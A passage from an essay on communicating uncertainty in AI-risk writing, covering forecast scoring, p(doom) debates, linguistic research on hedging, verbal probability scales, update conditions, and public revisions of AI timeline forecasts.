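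The institute had also hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run forecasts to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. Readers therefore can't yet settle the argument over AI risk by trusting whoever has the better record. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the probability of that at 1% and the experts at 9%.

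### Resilience and the quality of reasoning

Two people can state the same credence but differ in how readily they would revise it. Suppose one coin has come up heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, and another comes from a factory that makes coins with every possible bias in equal numbers. The right credence in heads on the next toss is 50% for both. If each coin then lands heads once, the credence rises to about 50.05% for the first coin and 67% for the second. The first credence is *resilient*, meaning that new evidence would barely change it. A Brier score for the first new toss doesn't reflect this difference, because both forecasts were 50%.

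Many probabilities about AI are like the one for the factory coin. Someone torn equally between a theory on which the risk of catastrophe is 10% and one on which it is 0.01% should say about 5%. A reader might take that as a settled judgement that the risk is moderate, when the author expects to end up near 10% or near zero once the theoretical question is answered. In the invented post, the author promises to drop from 70% to 40% if testers can still follow the models' reasoning in 2027. That promise gives readers some idea of how resilient the estimate is, which they could not get from the 70% alone.

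A resilient credence, one that hardly moves in response to new evidence, can still come from bad reasoning. A dogmatist's credence is resilient only because the dogmatist ignores evidence. An author who reasons well from the little evidence available may hold a credence that next month's experiment will overturn. Readers have to judge the reasoning from the argument itself, because a single outcome can be due to luck.

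### Should anyone put a number on AI catastrophe?

Writers on AI risk often state a "p(doom)", their probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024) that governments should not base decisions on these numbers. They don't object to such forecasting as an academic exercise, but they say that a government must justify its restrictions to the people it restricts, and that nobody can justify any particular p(doom).

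An insurer can justify an estimate of a driver's risk by pointing to the accidents of similar drivers, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count. Extending a trend from existing data wouldn't help much. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal suggests that a trend line through deaths from AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but it would describe today's systems, and people are worried about future ones. Theory can sometimes make up for missing data. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe in modern times, but astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and calculate how large an impact would have to be to cause one. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing comparable for AI, where the unknowns are future inventions and how people will govern them.

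That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In the persuasion tournament, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero. Participants argued for months and could earn money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

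Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't validate estimates of small risks either, because scoring rules barely penalize exaggerating them. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. An evaluator would need on the order of a trillion forecasts to have a 95% chance of seeing the better forecaster ahead on Brier scores.

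This figure assumes that the two forecasters predict different events, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and a similar calculation gives roughly 80,000 forecasts, about 800 of them on events with a true probability below 1%. The argument still holds, since nobody has 800 resolved questions that resemble the end of humanity. But the smaller number means that exaggeration is detectable in fields with plenty of rare events, such as insurance.

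Narayanan and Kapoor added that anyone who does rely on the tournament's estimates should use the superforecasters', because earlier research had found domain experts less accurate. The 2025 follow-up weakens that advice, because it found the two groups equally accurate overall and the superforecasters less accurate on AI. But forecasters who underestimate how soon AI will win a mathematics medal have not necessarily underestimated the chance that it kills everyone, and the experts' higher estimates of that risk could still be much too high.

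Narayanan and Kapoor have more faith in forecasts of AI milestones, which resolve soon enough to reveal forecasters' skill. But wording a question precisely enough to score may replace the question people cared about with a different one. When the two wrote, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the number but thought it mattered little, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

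Defenders of numerical forecasts reply that people who use vague words are also estimating the risk, but without stating their estimate. A minister who calls a risk "speculative" and declines to act, or who calls it "urgent", has judged whether it is large enough to justify action, but nobody can tell what the estimate was or notice when it changes. Two people who both call a risk "serious" may differ a hundredfold in their estimates without discovering it. If they gave numbers, they would see the disagreement, and others could later see whose view had changed and by how much.

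Narayanan and Kapoor's own essay supports this reply. They mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself an optimist with a p(doom) of 15%, and remark that this is about a thousand times what they would call optimistic. That implies a threshold of around 0.015%, which is far more informative than the word "optimistic". They also assert that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A commenter asked how they could be confident of that if the risk is so hard to estimate.

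The defenders' reply works well against anyone who would replace the numbers with adjectives, but less well against the worry about policy. An official who multiplies a 1% risk by eight billion lives gets 80 million expected deaths, which seems to justify almost any measure, but that figure is only as reliable as the 1%. Stating a guess as a number makes it clearer but no better founded. Forum authors mostly need clarity, because their readers want to compare views, but a government that plans to restrict an industry also needs the estimate to be well founded.

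In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) proposes reporting more than one number. His example is a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank, and don't know what is on the other three. How likely is a star on the next roll?

- *Belief* counts only the evidence in favour. One side of six certainly has a star, so Belief is 1/6, or about 17%.
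- *Plausibility* is what remains after subtracting the evidence against. Two sides certainly have no star, so Plausibility is 4/6, or about 67%.
- The probability is 1/3, if the unknown sides resemble the known ones, of which one in three has a star.

The gap between 17% and 67% comes from the three unknown sides. Once you had seen them all, Belief, Plausibility and probability would be the same number. The probability of 1/3 depends on an assumption about those sides. If you instead gave each one an even chance of having a star, the probability would be 1/6 + 3/6 × 1/2 = 5/12, or about 42%. Two sensible people who had seen the same three sides could report different probabilities while agreeing on Belief and Plausibility.

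For AI, Lohn would have experts divide their confidence into three parts that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. He calculates the probability of catastrophe by dividing the first part by the sum of the first two. An expert with 0.25, 0.75 and 0 and an expert with 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996 both get 25%, although the first claims to know everything relevant and the second knows almost nothing. Plausibility, which is the first part plus ignorance, is 25% for the first expert and 99.7% for the second.

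The second expert's probability is also far less resilient. If new evidence moved 0.004 from ignorance to certainty that no catastrophe will happen, the probability would halve, to 12.5%. Lohn suggests that some disputes about p(doom) may be of this kind. In a 2023 study, a group worried about AI put extinction by 2100 at 25% and a group of sceptics put it at 0.1%. Mathematically, both could have had the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.0005, and disagreed only about the evidence against it and how much they didn't know. Lohn doubts that they did, because their stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs differed too.

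He asks policymakers to consider how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't, in addition to the usual question of how probable it is. An alignment author could answer both questions about evidence in a couple of sentences below the stated probability, without new mathematics.

The results can also depend heavily on the rule used to combine experts' estimates. If two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and neither admits any ignorance, one standard rule gives a Plausibility of 4%, while another gives 32% because it treats their disagreement as ignorance. Lohn acknowledges that such "strange and varied outcomes" are an important shortcoming. He also grants that Belief and Plausibility may be less accurate than probabilities, since analysts have had more practice with probabilities, and says his main aim is to communicate risk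 better.

Ranges between Belief and Plausibility are also harder to score. The Brier score needs a single probability, and one roll of the die can't show that either 17% or 67% is wrong. With many such dice, the share of stars should fall between the two figures, but a cautious author can always widen the range. A Belief of 0 and a Plausibility of 1 express complete ignorance, and no outcome could count against them.

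## Hedging in scientific prose and how readers respond to stated doubt

Most sentences in alignment posts don't state a probability. Authors instead express doubt with words such as "may", "probably" and "I think", as scientists have long done. Linguists have counted these words in thousands of journal articles, and psychologists have tested how readers interpret them. Hardly any of this research is about web forums, but it helps to explain how much readers can learn from a phrase like "fairly confident".

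### What hedges are for

In *Hedges*, Lakoff (1973) used the term for "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy". He was interested in categories with blurred edges. A penguin is "sort of" a bird, but nobody would say that of a robin. Richard Nixon was "technically" a Quaker but not one "strictly speaking", because he met the definition without sharing the religious and ethical views. These hedges describe how well the penguin and Nixon fit their categories, not how sure the speaker is.

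Later linguists, including Hyland (2005) in *Prudence, Precision, and Politeness*, mostly use "hedge" for expressions of the writer's doubt. In writing about AI, this sense is easy to confuse with the earlier one. "The model sort of plans ahead" describes a partial ability, while "the model may plan ahead" expresses the author's uncertainty. An author can replace "may" with a probability, but if the claim is a 70% chance that the model "sort of plans ahead", readers still won't know what the model does.

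Writers use boosters, such as "clearly", to shut out other views, according to Hyland and Jiang (2016), in *Change of attitude?*.

Hyland found that academics hedge to be accurate, to protect themselves and to be polite. For example, a biologist who has seen two things occur together writes that one "may cause" the other, because the evidence supports nothing stronger. Rudkin (2026), in *From Writing Advice to Manuscript Governance*, argues that such a qualifier can be part of the claim itself, so an editor who cuts it to save words changes the argument. *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of bias in AI peer review, included instructions to rewrite papers with fewer hedges and more boosters without changing the strength of any claim. If Rudkin is right, nobody can follow both instructions in a sentence whose hedge is there for accuracy.

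Hedges also protect the writer. Academics build their reputations on bold claims and damage those reputations when the claims fail, so they look for ways to distance themselves from a guess. One way is to make the evidence the subject of the sentence, as in "the data suggest". A physicist told Hyland that the decisions about what the findings meant were the physicist's own, but that tying them closely to the results was more convincing.

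Politeness matters because a flat assertion leaves readers nothing to do but accept it, while an author who writes "we suggest" treats them as colleagues who still have to be persuaded. Greg Myers, who studied politeness in scientific articles, claimed in 1989 that an unhedged statement in a research article is probably not new knowledge. Choi, Tan and colleagues (2012), in *Hedge detection as a lens on framing in the GMO debates*, point out that Myers hedged this claim too, with "probably".

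A polite hedge can mislead anyone who reads it as a probability. Tan and Lee (2016), in *Talk it up or play it down?*, quote a 2005 US Federal Reserve meeting in which the chair, Alan Greenspan, was wrong about which commodities the CRB price index covered. An official named Kos replied, "I don't think steel is in the CRB." Steel wasn't in the index, and Tan and Lee presume that Kos knew this. He was softening a correction to his boss. Conversely, a sociologist told Hyland that he liked to sound strong and committed in print "even when I'm uncertain".

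Readers can't tell from the word "may" alone what purpose it serves, and Hyland thinks it often serves several at once. An author who writes "I think" on a forum may be reporting a credence of 60%, preparing an excuse in case they are wrong, or being polite to the person they are about to contradict.

### How often scientists hedge

Hyland counted the hedges in 56 journal articles, seven from each of eight disciplines, and interviewed academics about their choices. The articles averaged 14.6 hedges per 1,000 words. Marketing had the most (20.0), followed by philosophy (18.5) and applied linguistics (18.0). Biology (13.6) and sociology (13.3) were in the middle. Physics and mechanical engineering had 9.6 each, and electrical engineering had the fewest (8.2).

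How much writers hedge depends partly on how much background they share with their readers, so philosophers can hedge twice as often as physicists without being twice as unsure. Physicists work on narrow problems with colleagues who accept the same background, so they can leave much of it unsaid. Philosophers and marketing scholars can assume less and have to persuade the reader of more of each claim. Hedging also varies with the kind of text. In three disciplines that Hyland compared, hedges were almost three times as common in research articles as in textbooks, which mostly report what everyone in the field already accepts.

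Hyland also sees hedging as a skill that shows writers know their discipline's customs. A hedge in a journal article, like an epistemic status header on LessWrong, can therefore reflect custom as well as doubt. People come to alignment from philosophy, physics, software engineering and other fields, so a reader who judges two of them by how much they hedge is partly comparing the customs of their fields.

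Hedging customs also change over time. The table shows hedges per 10,000 words in two studies of leading journals, by Hyland and Jiang and by Yang and Guo (2025), in *“We find that…” changing patterns of epistemic positioning in research writing*.

| Field | Study | First year | Last year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied linguistics | Hyland and Jiang, 1965–2015 | 201.1 | 128.6 | −36% |
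| Sociology | Hyland and Jiang, 1965–2015 | 187.8 | 148.7 | −21% |
| Biology | Hyland and Jiang, 1965–2015 | 130.2 | 148.4 | +14% |
| Electrical engineering | Hyland and Jiang, 1965–2015 | 117.5 | 126.4 | +8% |
| Education | Yang and Guo, 1960–2020 | 143.8 | 88.1 | −39% |
| History | Yang and Guo, 1960–2020 | 132.6 | 84.3 | −36% |
| Mechanical engineering | Yang and Guo, 1960–2020 | 126.7 | 78.1 | −38% |
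| Physics | Yang and Guo, 1960–2020 | 117.9 | 70.6 | −40% |

Hyland and Jiang studied 360 articles, and Yang and Guo studied 240. Both pairs checked each word in context, since "could" expresses doubt in "this could be a result of the time spent" but not in "the model could not predict clustering". Both found that hedges have clearly become rarer in the social sciences and humanities. The trend in the sciences is less clear, and the two studies covered different sciences.

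Boosters also became rarer in most of these fields, including by 38% in applied linguistics, so authors don't seem to have swapped doubt for certainty. *The Wax and Wane of the Authorial Stance in Applied Linguistics Articles* also found declines in both hedges and boosters across 416 articles from 2000 to 2020. Authors increasingly state findings without indicating how sure they are.

Researchers disagree about why hedging has declined. Hyland and Jiang speculate that the social sciences have become more quantitative, which leaves less room for personal judgement. *Promoting research by reducing uncertainty in academic writing* (Yao, Wei and Wang, 2023) tracked hedges in the journal *Science* over 25 years and attributed the decline to an increasingly promotional style, according to the summary in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026).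 A news report quoted in Behind the Black's *Scientists increasingly put politics over uncertainty in their research papers* gives the figures as 115.8 hedges per 10,000 words in 1997 and 67.42 in 2021, a fall of about 42%. The blog's headline attributes this to politics, but counting words like "could" and "seem" can't establish whether politics, promotion or better evidence caused the fall.

AI writing tools may have added to the decline. *SciZoom* (2026) compared machine-learning abstracts from before and after large language models became common, and found that hedges fell by 22.8%, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive language did not increase. The paper interprets this as a sign that the tools remove caution, because a change in research norms would be expected to increase assertive language too. But in the older studies, hedges often declined without a rise in boosters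 decades before these tools existed, so the pattern is not specific to AI tools.

*Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) found that hedging had declined in abstracts on AI, statistics and quantitative biology but increased in medical ones. It concludes that scientific prose has shown no general shift towards assertiveness. It also warns that its word lists can't show how a word is used in context.

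### Hedging as a scientific tone

If readers associate hedging with science, advocates might gain some of science's authority by hedging. Choi and colleagues asked whether supporters or opponents of genetically modified crops wrote in a more "scientific" tone. They first had to establish that scientists hedge more than journalists do, which earlier researchers had disputed. One small study found that popular accounts remove the hedges from scientific findings, while another found plenty of hedges in popular articles on medicine.

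Two annotators labelled 200 random sentences about genetically modified food, half from journal abstracts and half from US newspapers. They agreed on 153 usable ones. Of these, 20% of the journal sentences and 28% of the newspaper sentences expressed uncertainty. The standard error of that 8-point difference is about 7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Software for detecting hedges then performed poorly on these texts, and the researchers did not go on to compare the two sides of the debate.

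Their definition of uncertainty also included vague attributions, such as "some people claim that this tastes better". A journalist who writes this isn't expressing a careful degree of doubt and may have found no one to quote. An annotator who counts the phrase as a hedge puts it in the same category as a biologist's "may". At least in this small sample, hedging didn't distinguish the scientific texts from the others, and a forum reader who treats it as a sign of scientific care may be rewarding vagueness.

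Tan and Lee studied whether other people are more likely to take up a speaker's points when the speaker hedges them. They used transcripts of the Federal Reserve committee that sets US interest rates, from 1977 to 2008. From each speech they took pairs of words that had been equally common in earlier meetings, one from a sentence with a hedge and the other from a sentence without one. They then checked which word other members used more often afterwards. Because both words came from the same speech, the speaker's status, such as being the chair, can't by itself explain why one was used more.

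Members repeated words from hedged sentences more often in later meetings, although the researchers had expected hedges to make repetition less likely. Within the same meeting, hedges made almost no difference. Words near superlatives, such as "lowest", came up slightly less often than the words they were paired with. The effect of hedging was clear for female speakers and close to zero for male speakers.

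Tan and Lee warn against treating this correlation as advice on how to influence a meeting. Members can repeat a word without agreeing with the person who said it. Members probably hedge most about questions that nobody can settle yet, and the committee has to come back to those questions. An alignment post full of "maybe" could attract a long discussion for the same reason, without persuading anyone.

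### What readers take "likely" to mean

In 1951 US intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a State Department official asked him what the phrase meant. Kent put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official because he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the others who had approved the phrase what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20.

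Kent proposed giving each phrase a fixed meaning:

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 points |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 |

Kent's scale has no phrase for a risk that an analyst puts at 15%, because "almost certainly not" stops at about 12% and "probably not" starts at 20%. Some of his colleagues objected to attaching numbers to such phrases at all. He called them poets and himself a mathematician. The eight words Gwern uses to label his confidence in his essays come from the same tradition.

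The UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has a similar scale. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, "likely" at least 66%, "unlikely" at most 33% and "very unlikely" at most 10%. The panel separately rates its confidence, from very low to very high, according to how good the evidence is and how consistent it is.

A scale of this kind makes authors more consistent but doesn't help readers who interpret the words in their own way. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, showed people sentences from the panel's reports and asked what probabilities the authors had in mind. Their answers differed markedly from the official meanings, even when they could consult the official scale.

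For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), Budescu, Por and colleagues tested readers in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers typically took the IPCC's probability terms to mean something closer to 50% than the panel intended, underestimating "very likely" and overestimating "very unlikely". Careless reading alone would produce some of this effect, since anyone who misjudges a phrase that means 95% has much more room to err downwards than upwards. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside each term, readers gave estimates closer to the official meanings and distinguished better between the terms.

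In a US sample, Budescu, Por and Broomell (2012) also found that people's interpretations varied with their politics and beliefs about climate change. Similarly, readers who already fear an AI catastrophe might take "a serious risk" to mean a higher probability than sceptics do.

Forum authors can make a phrase like "fairly confident" clearer by putting a number next to it, as in "fairly confident (about 75%)", which adds little length. A definition on another page, like the scale that Budescu's readers could consult, is likely to help less.

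### Whether admitting doubt costs trust

Authors may worry that readers will think less of them if they admit doubt, and some evidence supports this. Tan and Lee mention research in which witnesses who spoke in a "powerless" style seemed less credible in court. But in other settings people value hedging. Hyland and Jiang cite a study in which hedges helped predict how readers judged the quality of high school essays. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a paper on exaggeration in science, cites work suggesting that students who strengthen their claims without enough hedging seem less credible.

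How an author expresses doubt matters. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read a figure on a subject such as immigration or global warming, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement in words that it might be higher or lower. They then rated how uncertain the figure seemed and how much they trusted it and its source.

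Participants noticed the uncertainty, but their trust fell only a little, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers. A range such as "10% to 50%" may therefore reduce readers' trust less than "this is quite uncertain", and it is more informative. But the participants were judging single figures in short texts. An alignment post is usually a long argument by one person, and readers may react differently to doubt about a conclusion than to doubt about a statistic.

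Gaertig and Simmons (2018) distinguished doubt about an event from an adviser's lack of confidence. In the 11 studies of *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, 4,806 participants received advice before predicting uncertain events, such as the results of sports games. They thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave a probability or a range, or who said one outcome was more likely than another. When choosing between two advisers, they tended to prefer the one whose advice was uncertain.

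On this evidence, "I put 70% on this" is a better opening than "I'm not sure about this, but". Both admit that the claim could be false, but the first sounds like the judgement of someone who has thought about how likely it is. This is slightly worrying, because participants rated advisers on how they expressed themselves, and a writer can give a figure of 70% without having thought about it.

An author who sounds sure risks losing more credibility if readers later find a mistake. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports an experiment in which people judged witnesses in a fictional trial. Confident witnesses normally seem more credible than hesitant ones. But an error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it, and the less confident witness could end up seeming more credible. The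 researchers concluded that people try to work out how well a witness's confidence matches the facts.

This correction depends on readers finding out about the error. Participants in the experiments learned of it soon after the testimony, but few claims in alignment posts resolve that quickly, so an overconfident author can keep the benefits of sounding sure for a long time. The result also favours authors who vary their confidence from claim to claim. If a witness was unsure only about the detail that proved wrong, people have a reason to keep trusting the rest of the testimony. A single label at the top of a post doesn't give readers that reason, because it applies the same confidence to the claim that failed as to the rest.

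Nobody appears to have published an experiment on epistemic status headers themselves, though one wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could show people the same forceful essay with no label, with "60%" at the top, or with "60%" beside its weakest step, then ask how likely the conclusion is to be true. That would test Klein's suspicion that modest headers make people too trusting.

### One claim written three ways

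The invented post on AI reasoning rested on a belief about the effects of further training. The author could express doubt about it in any of these ways:

- "Further training may make the models' written reasoning harder for people to follow."
- "Epistemic status: fairly confident" at the top of the post, and several paragraphs later, "Further training will make the models' written reasoning harder for people to follow."
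- "I put 80% on further training making the models' written reasoning harder for people to follow."

The "may" in the first version makes it clear which claim is in doubt. Computational linguists use "scope" for the words a hedge applies to, and *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) describes how they treat finding a hedge and finding its scope as separate tasks. Here the scope is only the claim about training. But the sentence doesn't make clear how much doubt there is or give a reason for it. Hyland and Jiang think "may" suggests roughly even odds, but note that it can also mean only that circumstances permit something to happen. One reader could take the claim as unlikely, and another could take it as an obvious point stated politely.

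The header applies to the whole post, so readers can't tell which claim is in doubt. They also have to guess at a probability, as Kent's colleagues did. Someone who follows a link straight to the later paragraph will see a prediction with no sign of doubt. But a header has room to explain the doubt, for example by saying that no expert has checked the post.

The sentence with a number shows which claim is in doubt and by how much. Readers can also check whether the author's beliefs are consistent. The author gave a 70% chance that a leading company would announce that it no longer relies on reading its models' reasoning. If this has almost no chance of happening unless the belief about training is true, the author must think that belief is at least 70% likely. If they put it at 80%, they must also think an announcement is about 88% likely if the reasoning becomes harder to follow, because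 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. A critic might accept the 80% but find the 88% absurd, since companies have many reasons not to announce such a thing. Readers couldn't have found that disagreement if the author had written only "may" or "fairly confident".

Even with the number, readers don't know why the author has doubts or whether "harder to follow" means slightly harder or completely unreadable. The author could instead write: "I put 80% on outside testers understanding less of leading models' reasoning at the end of 2027 than they do now. One of my two experiments showed a drop, but only in small models." The header could then keep the facts that concern the whole post, such as the missing expert check. Few people would want to read an essay written entirely in sentences like these, so they are best saved for the one or two claims that everything else depends on.

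## Saying what would change one's mind

The invented post on AI reasoning ended with a promise to lower its forecast about 2028 from 70% to 40% if outside testers could still follow most leading models' reasoning at the end of 2027. In an update condition like this, an author commits in advance to how a particular observation or argument would change their credence.

Falsifiability is a related property of theories. A theory is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it, regardless of who believes it. An update condition is the evidence that would change a particular person's mind, which can be much weaker than a contradiction. What testers find in 2027 could give this author a good reason to lower a 70% forecast about 2028, even though it couldn't contradict the forecast. Conversely, a scientist with a falsifiable theory may never say which result would make them abandon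 it.

Reporting a change of mind afterwards differs from saying beforehand what would cause one. Someone who writes "GPT-5 made me less worried" may be right, but readers can't tell whether a more capable GPT-5 would have made the writer more worried or whether the writer would have found that reassuring too.

Authors find it harder to name in advance an argument that would change their mind than an observation that would, because an author who can spell out a convincing argument against their view should already have changed it. They can still say what a missing argument would have to show. In the invented post, the author might promise to reconsider if somebody showed how a model could finish a long, dangerous task without writing down any of the steps.

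### Why a condition must work in both directions

Call the claim H and the evidence E. Either E appears or it doesn't, so

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

where P(H | E) is the credence in H after seeing E. Today's credence must therefore equal the average of the credences one expects to hold later, counting each in proportion to its chance.

Suppose an author's credence in a claim is 30%. They see a 25% chance that some piece of evidence will appear, and say they would go up to 60% if it did. If x is their credence when the evidence doesn't appear, then 0.30 = 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × x, so they have to go down to 20%. An author who would stay at 30% has an average future credence of 37.5%, and should say 37.5% today. It is therefore incoherent to say that some evidence would raise one's confidence but that its absence wouldn't lower it.

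Statisticians call this the law of total expectation, and rationalists call it conservation of expected evidence. Yudkowsky's essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* begins with a priest's 1631 account of how courts condemned witches. By his account, the courts took a bad life as proof of guilt, but also a good one, because witches try to seem virtuous. They treated both fear and calm in prison as proof too, so none of these observations could affect the verdict.

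The rule covers the size of a change in belief as well as its direction. According to LessWrong's reference page *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a large chance of weak evidence one way must balance a small chance of strong evidence the other way.

In the invented post, the author's confidence would drop from 70% to 40% if testers could still follow the reasoning. An author who sees a 25% chance of that result must go up to 80% if the testers can't follow it. With a 50% chance, the author would have to go up to 100%, which is absurd. So the promise makes sense only if the author thinks the testers will probably fail, although the post doesn't mention this.

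*A Bear Case* (Ruthenis, 2025), a LessWrong post, predicts that language models won't lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Ruthenis wasn't fully committed to this view, but expected the probability of the alternatives "to evaporate by this year's end". Expecting to become more confident can be coherent, but only if the author also sees a chance of becoming less confident. Someone who is 80% sure may see an 80% chance of becoming certain by December, as long as they also see a 20% chance that their view will be disproved by then, which authors tend to leave out.

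The rule applies only to people who expect to respond sensibly to evidence. Someone who expects to become more worried only because they will soon live with worried people has no reason to become more worried now.

### How conditions fail

Some conditions can't be observed until it is too late to matter. When readers asked what would change Ruthenis's mind, Ruthenis listed achievements that included finishing a Pokémon game at the first attempt, solving coding, and making human decision-makers superfluous. One commenter objected that this amounted to changing one's mind once language models *are* AGI. Another defended the list on the grounds that people have often assumed a task required general intelligence and then watched a narrow program do it, as happened with chess, so an honest sceptic may have only very hard tests left. The defender conceded that, if so, nobody may see AGI coming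 until the last moment. This is a fair defence of Ruthenis's honesty, but the list still doesn't give readers the warning they need.

Other conditions are so extreme that they are very unlikely to be met. An author with a credence of 30% in catastrophe might promise to raise it to 95% if an AI system killed a million people in the coming year. If they give that event a 1% chance, by their own estimate there is a 99% chance that they will only have to lower their credence to 29.3%.

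Authors can also reinterpret a condition once it is met. Ruthenis made an exception for the case where "math is solved", which might invalidate the other predictions. AI systems have since advanced a great deal in mathematics, and many readers would say that the exception now applies. Someone defending the predictions could still insist that math isn't solved until no open problem remains. Gwern's advice to imagine a hostile judge would have helped here, as it does with forecasts.

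Finally, an author may never return to the condition. A date helps, because readers then know when to ask.

### Two forecasters who went back

Many AI forecasters rely on a measure called "time horizon" from METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need to do the software tasks that the model completes about half the time.

ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, looked back at arguments for expecting very fast progress that year. Such progress might have meant a horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes, according to the figures in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*. The horizon had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically, so progress was faster than before but not dramatically so. ryan_greenblatt reported this and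 revised the forecast. The August post describes the eight-hour mark in hindsight, so it is somewhere between an update condition and an explanation after the fact.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published a forecast of the longest time horizon any model would have at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The best model at the time had a horizon of about five hours. Seven weeks later, a new model reached about 12 hours, compared with the six or seven expected from the old trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts much too conservative, ten months before anyone could score them.

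A forecast with a range works as an update condition even if the author never calls it one, because readers can see which results would surprise her. But the measure had become unreliable because METR's test had few tasks long enough to challenge the new model. The 95% interval around the model's 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If Cotra had promised to change her mind at ten hours, nobody could have been sure whether the model had reached that point.

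Her "(again)" matters too. Someone who keeps erring in the same direction should allow for that in the next forecast.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. It gave dates and numbers, so readers could check it. In a thread on *tdko's Shortform*, one reader pointed out that models were scoring 75% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, when the scenario required 85% by the end of that month.

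In November 2025 the authors added a note to "AI 2027" explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. These are compatible, since a forecaster might give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other single year, and still think AGI will probably arrive after 2029. But a clarification made after criticism can look like a retreat unless the whole distribution was public from the start.

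The group, now called the AI Futures Project, revises its forecasts roughly every quarter. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI counts as an automated coder if a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for that work. In August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) barely changed their dates but criticised their own method. They had been extrapolating METR's time horizons, and admitted that they didn't know what horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough.

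The large revision came on 10 November. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that the use of AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up that large by November had a probability under 4% in the most aggressive version of their model. All of them now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The term means that a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, had previously given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

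The post is a good example of a public revision because it states what the authors believed before, how surprised they were, which evidence moved them most, and possible reasons why their model was wrong. Other methods in the post gave dates from 2027 to mid-2028, so the conclusion doesn't rest on one formula, but all of it depends heavily on METR's estimate. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. A later estimate near 1.3 would be an obvious reason for anyone who changed their mind in November to update again.

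All three revisions in 2026 brought the dates closer, which does not necessarily break the rule about expected evidence. Under that rule, forecasters who expect their probability for a claim to change in one direction on average should change it now. They can still expect many small changes one way and a rare large one the other way, and the rule applies to the probability of a fixed claim, not to median dates. Suppose a surprise with a 4% chance of happening would take a forecaster from 50% to 90% on some claim. Without the surprise, they should fall only to about 48%. Most quarters should then bring small changes and a few should bring large ones. Three revisions are too few to tell whether the group has a bias.

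*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) is more precise about which beliefs should change. Better AI does more research work, which adds to the total research effort, which produces better AI. METR's report greatly strengthened Davidson's belief in the first step. It changed his view of the second only slightly, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. He therefore became much more confident in early automation of AI research but only moderately more confident in an "intelligence explosion", in which progress then keeps accelerating, a difference that a single new forecast date would have hidden.

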